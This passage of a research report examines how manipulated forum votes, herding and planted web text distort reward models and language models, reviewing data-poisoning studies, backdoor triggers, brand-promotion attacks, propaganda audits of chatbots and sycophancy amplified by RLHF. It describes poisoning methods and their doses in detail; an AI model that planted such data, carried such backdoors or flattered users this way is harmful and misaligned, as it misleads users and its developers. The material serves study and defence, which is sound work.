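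The true figure could fall outside this range, because the detection rate comes from one political operation eight years ago and applies to accounts rather than comments. If Reddit caught only a tenth of spam, even the 25,000 figure would imply that nearly 2% of new posts and comments were undetected spam. The calculation also gives an average for the whole site, but marketers have much more reason to plant comments where people ask which knife or supplement to buy than in a forum about social science.

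Under the same assumption, nearly 2 million fake votes survive each day. If each targeted post or comment received 20, they would affect 0.8% of posts and comments, and about 1.6% of random pairs would contain at least one affected item. The share could be higher in a preference dataset, because filters like SHP's minimum score remove comments that nobody voted for, so comments with paid votes make up more of what remains.

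With Reddit's permission, an auditor could narrow the range by buying 1,000 votes from several sellers for harmless posts the auditor had written. The auditor would not tell the detection team which posts these were, and would count how many votes remained after an hour, a day and a week. The votes would cost about $20 at the advertised price. The test would directly measure the share of bought votes that Reddit detects and how long the rest have to influence real voters.

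## What does a reward model learn from distorted votes?

The rough estimate for Reddit is that about 1.6% of random pairs contain a post or comment with undetected fake votes. Training on those pairs might barely harm a reward model, or it might teach the model to favour a particular brand. The effect depends more on whether the wrong labels have something in common than on how many there are.

### From wins to rewards

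In the Bradley–Terry model, every text has a strength, and the chance that people prefer A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

If A has a strength of 4 and B has a strength of 1, A wins 80% of the time. Strengths must be positive, but a neural network's output can be any number, so developers treat the output as the logarithm of the strength and call it the reward. A's chance of winning then depends only on the difference between the two rewards, as in the standard formula for reward models.

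Adding 10 to every reward would therefore not change any prediction. In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

To fit the rewards to recorded pairs, developers give the model a penalty for each pair, equal to −ln(predicted chance of the recorded winner). The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the winner a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the total, and surprising results pull on them hardest. If one kind of reply beats another in a share w of pairs, the pulls balance when the predicted chance is also w, which happens when

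reward gap = ln(w / (1 − w))

A forum dataset contains only one label for each pair of comments, so the model can't learn w from a single pair. It has to pool pairs whose texts have something in common, and from these it learns how much a clear explanation, a joke or a brand name changes the odds of winning.

### Why some errors cancel out and others don't

Suppose people prefer one kind of reply to another 80% of the time, and an accident flips 10% of the labels at random. If p is the true preference and e is the error rate, the recorded preference is

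(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p at 0.8 and e at 0.1, this gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. The better kind of reply still gets the higher reward, but the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. The ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

Random errors make learning slower. If a fraction e of votes is flipped at random, a narrow lead shrinks to 1 − 2e of its size, and detecting it takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of votes are flipped and about six times as many when 30% are.

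Now suppose people don't care whether a reply names a certain brand, so replies that name it beat replies that don't half the time. A marketer then plants wins for the brand in 30% of these pairs. The brand now wins

30% + (70% × 50%) = 65%

of them, and the model learns to add ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 to the reward of any reply that names it. Collecting more data with the same share of planted wins would only make the model more certain of this figure.

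Planted pairs can promote a brand even if they make up less than 0.1% of the dataset. In a dataset the size of SHP, 300 planted wins are enough if 1,000 pairs mention the brand in only one of their two replies. If 100,000 pairs did, the same 300 would raise its win rate only to 50.15%. Rarely mentioned brands are therefore much easier to promote than famous ones, although the model still needs enough examples to learn the name.

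Pairs in which both replies name the brand, or neither does, don't affect whether a reward model favours naming it. Similarly, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that only comparisons between a reply that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it can make a reward model favour agreement.

Herding can produce either kind of error, depending on whether the first votes go to comments by chance or regularly favor a certain kind of comment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw a similar distinction for paid raters working under stress. They hypothesize, but have not tested, that a shared, lasting shift in judgment would remain after averaging.

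### How much random error can a reward model take?

Reward models cope with random errors fairly well. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. Because guessing is right 50% of the time, the low end of that range can be close to chance. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right only 55% of the time. As the formula predicts, the models mostly became less confident instead of reversing their preferences.

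*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% were wrong. Performance followed the same trend as with perfect labels, though less closely, probably because averaging out the errors would have taken more comparisons.

These error rates are close to the one GuessTheKarma suggests for Reddit images, where most players disagreed with the scores in 32% of pairs. If those disagreements are unrelated to what the images show, a reward model trained on the scores could still learn roughly what people like.

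However, accuracy does not always show the full damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of people's choices between two language model replies. Flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model changed its choice on 11% of the test pairs. The average reward gap halved for a small model when 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one when 33% were wrong. For an 80% preference, the formula above predicts that the gap halves at 22%.

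The models in Wu's experiment also relied more on length as label errors increased. The correlation between a reply's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped. Random errors may therefore make a model more dependent on superficial features, even when the errors don't favour any feature.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the closest 30% of pairs, the small model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he flipped the clearest 30%. Most errors in forum data are probably in close pairs, the more harmful kind. But Wu flipped all the close pairs, and a forum should get about half of them right by chance, so the experiment overstates the harm.

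### When the errors follow the text

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares random errors with errors tied to length. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model picked the better reply.

| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
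| Original | 63.3% |
| 10% flipped at random | 62.3% |
| 10% flipped to favour shorter replies | 51.7% |

The same number of wrong labels lowered accuracy by one percentage point in one case and by almost 12 in the other, which left the model barely better than guessing. A simple example shows how this could happen. If longer replies win 55% of pairs and someone switches the winner from the longer reply to the shorter one in 10% of all pairs, longer replies win only 45%. The model then learns to score longer replies lower, and does so on every pair, including the 90% with correct labels.

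Systematic errors can do less harm than this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used labels that also recorded how strong each preference was. Replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%, while consistent errors in how raters used the scale left it between 80.8% and 84.6%. Raters who call every preference "strong", for example, don't make any particular kind of text win more often.

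Methods designed for random errors are an unreliable defence against errors that depend on features of the text. Cho and colleagues tested Dr. DPO, which is meant to cope with noisy labels, and found that it did worse than ordinary DPO once 20% of labels were wrong in a way tied to length. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) had more success with a method that estimates, from features of the text, how likely each label is to be wrong. The researchers could check these estimates because they had created the errors themselves, but a developer using forum votes has no list of known errors to check against.

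*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested the extreme case, in which preferences are planted. It added 3,500 pairs to SHP, equal to 1% of its training data, to promote favourable or unfavourable mentions of six names, including Coca-Cola and Pfizer. This raised from 64.7% to 89.8% the share of cases in which the reward model scored a reply with the planted mention above the reply Reddit users had liked. The model's accuracy on ordinary SHP pairs stayed at about 73%, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the manipulation. Despite their small share of the dataset, the planted pairs were probably most of the pairs in which the two replies differed in whether or how they mentioned one of these names.

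Smaller amounts can work too. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied the share of planted pairs in HH-RLHF from 0.01% to 5% and found a strong log-linear relationship between that share and how often the finished model mentioned the target. The result gives no sign of a threshold below which planted pairs are harmless.

In both studies, the researchers put the pairs straight into the dataset. The results show how a model responds to planted labels, but not how easily a marketer could plant them through a forum, where comments would have to get past moderators and rank above competing comments.

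### How training enlarges a small preference

A reward of 0.62 for a brand name sounds modest, but developers train the language model to seek high rewards. Shapira and colleagues use a standard result for what this training produces in the ideal case:

new chance of a reply ∝ old chance × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for changing the model. Suppose a model names the brand in 1% of its answers, and those answers are otherwise as good as the rest. The share rises to 1.8% when β is 1 and to 18% when β is 5.

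Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of this effect with public reward models. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies got the higher average reward. When the researchers generated more candidate replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

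Baumgärtner and colleagues saw a much larger effect. They had a language model write 32 replies to each prompt, trained it on the ones the reward model scored highest, and repeated this twice. For four of the six names, a model trained on SHP with favourable planted mentions ended up praising the name in reply to at least 95% of test prompts, whatever the topic. Unfavourable mentions never reached that rate. The researchers had also added planted replies to the language model's initial training examples, so the reward model was not the only cause. A clean reward model picked few replies with planted mentions until most of the replies contained them. Using different sources for the two models' training data would therefore offer some protection.

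Training amplifies accidental preferences in the same way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer replies in the original data. If herding gives jokes or confident answers a slight edge in forum labels, the finished model could favor them much more strongly than the forum did.

### Which replies get the early votes?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that distinguish winning replies from losing ones in seven preference datasets, including SHP. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired replies and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the results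 for SHP:

| Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| A definite answer without qualifications | +8 | 12% |
| Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 | 11% |

Herding could plausibly contribute to these figures. People can read and vote for a one-liner within seconds, while a careful answer takes longer to read, and a confident one may look right before anyone has checked it. If readers didn't care whether an answer was qualified, early votes could produce the 8-point difference by deciding only about 8% of the relevant pairs in favour of the definite answer.

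But Reddit users may simply like these things. Jokes count against a reply in HH-RLHF, where nobody could see earlier votes, but the people, questions and replies were also different, so hidden votes may not explain the contrast. Movva and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Because they held length constant, their figures can't show whether brevity helps.

SHP's timing condition complicates the explanation because the first comment in a thread can never win a pair. If people tend to post jokes early, the dataset should make jokes look less popular than they are. Jokes still win slightly more often, so either readers like jokes or jokes collect votes unusually fast. Askell and colleagues' Reddit data seems to have no timing condition, so jokes there could also benefit from being posted early.

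On the mental health forums that Ye and colleagues studied, the early replies that attracted extra upvotes scored lower than later ones on all seven qualities GPT-4 rated, including empathy. A reward model trained on those votes without accounting for when each reply was posted could learn to undervalue empathy.

Removing a feature's advantage would be risky for a developer who doesn't know how much of it is genuine. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two attempts to stop reward models from favouring long replies. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer reply.

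### Does a large score gap make a label reliable?

Ethayarajh and colleagues advise using only pairs in which one score is at least twice the other. When they tested this filter on the cooking forum, together with a limit of five pairs per post, accuracy improved on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5, and they saw "no real downsides".

The filter removes many weak labels. A lead of 105 to 100 is weak evidence of which comment people prefer, and GuessTheKarma's players agreed with Reddit far more often when the gap was large. But the cooking test used Reddit scores to judge the model, so it shows that the filter helps a model predict those scores, but not whether it helps predict what people would choose independently.

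Cumulative advantage can also produce a large ratio between the downloads of two equally good songs. Suppose both songs are equally visible in the urn model, with the setting that fits Music Lab's ranked list. In the long run, one song ends up with at least twice as many downloads as the other about a third of the time. If people chose independently, this would practically never happen after 500 downloads. The filter would keep pairs with such a large ratio as examples of a strong preference.

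A ratio also ignores the size of the scores. A pair of comments with 4 and 2 points passes, although they differ by only two votes, while a pair with 900 and 500 points fails. Also requiring a minimum number of votes would remove the first pair, but it wouldn't remove pairs in which a few early votes grew into a large lead.

Restricting the data to pairs with a clear winner may have another drawback. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and that reversing their labels made it better, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. But a model trained only on the strongest preferences quickly fitted its training data and learned surface patterns. If jokes and slang are among the patterns that separate very popular comments from ignored ones, a strict filter could make the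 model rely on them more.

### The effect of herding on a trained model

No published experiment appears to have measured how much forum herding changes a trained model. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn about this effect but don't estimate its size. In the experiments on wrong labels, the researchers chose which labels to change, so the results show the effect of a given pattern of errors but not which pattern forum votes contain.

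Researchers could test how distorted votes affect a reward model by training two models on the same Stack Exchange answers, one with ordinary vote totals and the other with totals corrected for position and herding. They could then compare the rewards each model gives to pairs of answers that differ only in tone, such as a cautious answer and a confident version of it. The result would depend on how well the correction works.

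A blind test of forum pairs would avoid that problem, and 1,000 pairs would be enough to examine an existing reward model rather than train a new one. Researchers would select the pairs where the blind raters disagreed with the forum, leaving out any the model had trained on. If the forum's errors were unrelated to the text, the model could not predict them, and its choices should match the raters' about as often as they do on equally close pairs that the forum got right. If they matched less often, the model would have learned the forum's errors along with its members' tastes.

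## Can planted web text change what a trained model says?

Planted votes can reach a reward model only if a developer trains on them. Planted text can reach a chatbot more easily, either through the pages a developer uses for pretraining or through the chatbot's own web searches. In experiments, fairly small amounts of planted text have changed how models behave after training. But the best-known cases of chatbots repeating planted propaganda seem to come mostly from web searches.

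### Did the model learn it or look it up?

If a chatbot finds a false claim on a propaganda site while searching, the company can block the site the same day, but blocking it won't remove a claim the model absorbed in training. The Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), calls full retraining the only remedy for absorbed claims, though further training can weaken some effects.

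There are several ways to tell which of the two happened:

- Ask the same question with web search turned off. If the false answer disappears, the chatbot probably found it online.
- Compare dates. A model can't have learned in training about a claim that first appeared after its training data ends.
- Give the model the opening of a planted document, without web access, and see whether it continues word for word.
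- Train two copies of a model, one with the planted text and one without, and compare their answers.

A link to a propaganda site shows that the chatbot retrieved the page. When a chatbot gives a false answer without a link, the model may have learned the claim in training, accepted a false premise in the question, or made something up. Only the last test shows that the text caused the answer, and outsiders can't run it on a commercial model.

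DFRLab tried the third test on a 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the first sentence, a large Meta model without chatbot training reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl, the public web archive, had saved the article at least 17 times that year. But the same model could not reproduce articles from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so models don't necessarily memorise text that is in the archive. A model that can reproduce the RT article may also still describe its claims as false when asked about them.

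DFRLab is most concerned about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says this will almost certainly skew future models' answers, but it could not test that because the Meta model's data ends in December 2023. The 40,000 pages equal about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion items in one monthly release of the archive. Whether that is enough to skew answers depends on what else the archive contains on the same subjects.

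### What 250 documents can do

Researchers knew that planting training text was possible before anyone measured how much it would take. Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider could have placed chosen material in ten popular datasets, though they knew of no real attack of this kind. Some of these datasets were vulnerable partly because they listed web addresses instead of storing the pages, so the content could change before a developer downloaded it.

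The best-known measurement comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input. 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text.

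This effect is much narrower than a change of opinion. The models behaved normally unless the phrase appeared, so most users would never notice the effect. The phrase also almost never appeared in ordinary text, so little else in the training data could counteract the planted documents. A model trained on 250 articles praising one side in a war is also trained on a great many others about that war. DFRLab cites the study as showing that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, but the study shows this only for prompts that contain the phrase.

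Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the effect survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this switching.

### Planted opinions

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to an opinion. They pretrained small models on web text mixed with short passages that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They then checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They checked again after instruction tuning, the first step in turning a pretrained model into an assistant. These are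 the results for the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters:

| Planted share of pretraining text | Favours promoted company after pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest dose of planted text raised the preference by 11 percentage points, and a dose a hundred times larger raised it by only 19. Instruction tuning then cut the effect to 2 or 3 points, which could be chance, since Graf and colleagues used only 20 test statements for each pair of companies. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Commercial models might keep even less, but they are far larger than any model in the experiment, so the trend may not extend to them.

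The smallest dose, 0.001% of the model's roughly 52 billion training tokens, is still 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. To estimate how many planted comments would reach the training data, Graf and colleagues simulated adding comments to archived web pages. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those were on pages that passed the language and quality filters, so about 4% of planted comments would end up in the training data.

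Only 3.4% of pages had comments, so an attacker could affect 0.13% of all pages. Graf and colleagues note that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of a modern training dataset. But to reach that figure, an attacker would have to plant a comment on every page with a comment section.

The strongest evidence that web text can shift a model's political answers comes from text that is not known to have been written for AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a Meta model trained on little Chinese text and trained it further on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model answered no and cited the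 "people's democracy".

Other Chinese news on the same events, and ordinary Chinese web pages, also made the answers more favourable, but by less. So some of the shift came from training on Chinese text in general. The experiment also made influence easier than usual, because the model had been trained on little competing Chinese text and the new articles came near the end of its training.

Commercial models were probably trained on similar material. Waight and colleagues found long overlaps with state-coordinated news in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a public training dataset. Among documents that mentioned various political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. When they gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of this news, the models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. On their companion website, they report that human raters compared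 Chinese and English answers to the same questions and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75% of the time. This is consistent with an effect of state media, but uncensored Chinese writers might also be more favourable to China than English-speaking writers are.

### Why two audits of the same propaganda disagreed

The Pravda network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. Researchers therefore suspected that it was writing for machines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested leading chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims a third of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

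A few weeks later, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test and got 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They blamed "data voids", topics with few reliable sources, rather than grooming.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each asked in 3 ways | 13 prompts, each repeated 8 times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
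| Answers that linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two tests found nearly the same rate of chatbot links to the network, but very different rates of answers counted as false. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim.

A third of NewsGuard's prompts also imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, and some of these included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The overall figure of 33% therefore doesn't tell us how often ordinary users would get a false answer. It would have been the same if all of those prompts had succeeded and all the others had failed. But six of the ten chatbots also repeated a false claim when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which an ordinary user might ask. (He didn't ban it.)

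The 5% figure has its own weaknesses. Repeating a prompt shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, but the study used only 13 prompts, and three of them were about broad claims that the press had already debunked. Results also varied between chatbots. Based on the percentages Alyukov and colleagues report, 14 of the 21 false answers came from Google's Gemini.

Their data-void explanation is more convincing than their rate. Nearly all the links to the Pravda network came in answers to very specific questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. But data voids don't rule out grooming. Someone who invents an event and publishes a hundred articles about it is deliberately filling a void, and at first no reliable reports will contradict them. Sadeghi, who led NewsGuard's audit, also wrote in Lawfare in June 2025 that disinformation can exploit data voids. The results do suggest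 that flooding the web had little effect on well-covered subjects.

Neither audit distinguished what the chatbots learned in training from what they retrieved from the web when answering. At least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers NewsGuard found included no link to the Pravda network, but that doesn't show the claims came from training. The chatbots could have found the same claims on other sites, and two of the chatbots never cited sources.

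Newer audits also give different rates:

- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard in which six chatbots debunked claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The other quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures.
- The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, including one that Ukraine puts dead soldiers in meat products. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, 16.6% of answers endorsed such claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 52% rejected them. OpenAI objected that Demos had used a retired model that was never the public ChatGPT.
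- Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, found that Anthropic's chatbot repeated Russian falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to typical users' questions. They present this as a sign that Claude has become more vulnerable, but with only 20 answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

NPR's test is the most useful for judging the practical harm because it included a comparison with ordinary search. The chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false claim completely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. All the claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers asked about them in mid-July, so most were probably too recent for the models to have learned in training. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether planted text has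 influenced the models themselves.

### How well do the defences work?

Developers routinely remove duplicate documents, which should make it harder for a model to memorise an article that the archive has saved 17 times. Removing duplicates does much less against a claim repeated in different words or on different pages. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, this made no difference to how many planted comments survived, presumably because the pages they were on had different text.

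Quality filters aren't designed to detect lies. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed their full set of filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference they did not consider significant. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found 30 propaganda documents per million in the high-quality part of a training dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, but only 2 per million in the low-quality part. Propaganda sites imitate news articles, so a filter that favors the style of news may score them higher than an honest but badly written forum post.

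Some developers rewrite web text with a language model before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims, since paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning.

Blocking known sources works better, but it misses text that spreads to other sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data was filtered to exclude the Pravda network. NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding domains and takes its claims from other sites anyway. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state news came from a known government or news site, so a list of such sites would have missed most of them. The same problem arises when a chatbot searches the web. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network directly, it began citing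 the network's posts on a Russian social media site.

On sites where people correct pages quickly, such as Wikipedia, the timing of data collection can help keep out planted text. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying pages at unpredictable times, or waiting before adding new edits so that moderators can undo vandalism first. On a forum, waiting helps only if moderators eventually notice the planted comment, and they often can't tell it from a sincere one.

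Instruction tuning had the largest measured effect, removing most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' bigger models. But it may only hide the preference, and they did not test whether later training could bring it back.

### When genuine text is scarce

Although the web contains a lot of genuine text, planted text can have more influence on questions that few genuine documents answer, because pretraining pushes a model towards the proportions in its data. If 1,000 planted documents give one answer to a question and 99,000 genuine ones give another, the planted answer has a share of 1%. If there are only 200 genuine documents, its share is 83%. (These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't weigh all documents equally.) Rare brands are easier to promote through planted preference labels for the same reason.

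The amount of planted text needed to change a model's answer depends on how much genuine text addresses the same question, not on how much mentions the subject. The web is full of text about Boeing and Airbus, yet planted text making up 0.001% of the training data was enough to shift Graf and colleagues' pretrained models. One possible reason is that few pages say outright which company's planes are better. The gibberish experiment is the extreme case, because practically no genuine text contained the phrase.

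Models are more vulnerable to planted text in some languages than in others. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the difference to the sources available in each language. Languages with little text online may be even easier to fill with planted material. But the language a model is adapted for doesn't reliably predict which side its answers favor. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, compared how four models built on the same base answered questions about the war in Ukraine. In Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian claims least, and the one adapted for Russian speakers resisted them most.

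The clearest test of scarcity concerns retrieval. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one page on each of 56 topics with little reliable coverage, then asked three chatbots about them. Material from the page, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of answers, and only about 27% of those answers included a warning. The questions named the pages' subjects, so these figures apply to someone who has already heard of an obscure product and looks it up, not to someone asking for general advice.

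On news topics, a void usually closes once journalists or fact-checkers respond. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. An obscure supplement or a new brand of knife may never get that attention. If the company selling it wrote most of the comments about it, a developer who collects every page on the subject will still have mostly the company's opinion.

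## Do judgments collected directly from people avoid the problem?

Instead of taking people's preferences from the web, developers can pay people to compare answers, let visitors to a public site vote on them, ask a chatbot's users to rate its replies, or have another AI model do the comparing. These judges normally can't see earlier votes, so herding largely disappears. But paid raters may favor long answers or let a chatbot do their work, developers can game a public vote, and users may reward flattery.

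### Paying people to compare answers

Paid rating comes closest to independent judgment, because the rater sees two answers side by side without any scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an Nvidia dataset (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five people independently judged each pair. They could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, but couldn't declare a tie.

The raters often disagreed, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team raised this to 0.88 by using only the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropping pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Some of the rise was inevitable, because removing the judgments that differ most increases agreement whatever the reason they differed. A rater who disagrees with the others may be careless or may just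 have unusual taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference rating typically has no "true label" to check a rater against.

Raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Better models may have written more of the second answers, or people may favour what they read last. Developers can largely correct for either by randomising the order.

Other biases are harder to remove. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. If most raters share such a bias, adding more raters won't average it out. Lambert also mentions that the AI researcher John Schulman asked whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies, since people may favour an answer that agrees with them.

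Developers also influence these judgments. They agree with data companies on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases, so the labels partly reflect what the developers wanted people to prefer. This is more open than planting votes on a forum, but the raters are still not expressing their unprompted taste.

Tired raters may fall back on quick impressions. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgments about what personal information AI agents should reveal, gave its raters less work per assignment after three small trials. It is less clear whether fatigue pushes many raters in the same direction.

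Even attentive raters may not hold their preferences firmly. Wu had people compare unfamiliar texts, then secretly swapped their choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that many of the original choices were too weak or too quickly forgotten for people to defend, though they weren't necessarily random.

Paid comparisons are also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a small contract at about $500,000, with the data delivered in weekly batches over roughly six weeks. He expects developers to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality.

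### When the raters use AI

People paid for their judgments may use a chatbot to produce them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Their paper, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that AI had helped to produce 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half.

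More recent estimates of AI use vary widely by recruitment platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using AI or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These made up 83.7% of participants on Mechanical Turk but only 8% on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

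About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some worked together or that one person ran several accounts. If so, paid rating has the same problem as a forum where one person votes many times.

Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among the 50 people they asked. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of those participants may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

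Researchers don't always remove answers they suspect AI wrote. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 100 of whom had paid people online for written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written, and six of the 44 had left such answers in their data unmarked. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

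All these figures concern written answers. Choosing between two replies takes one click, so raters have less reason to use AI and leave less evidence if they do. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. Leading chatbots got it right, so these participants had probably used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly on the rest. If preference raters do the same, a well-written explanation may accompany a random choice. Random errors harm a reward model less than a chatbot's consistent preferences would, but the developer still pays for choices that provide no information.

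Some projects openly give raters AI help. *PrivacyAlign* asks raters to choose between two answers, then shows them an AI's comparison of the answers and lets them revise their choice. This resembles a forum that reveals the score only after someone has voted. The AI's comparison may influence the revised choice but not the first one.

### Voting between anonymous models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has let the public compare models since 2023. A visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons.

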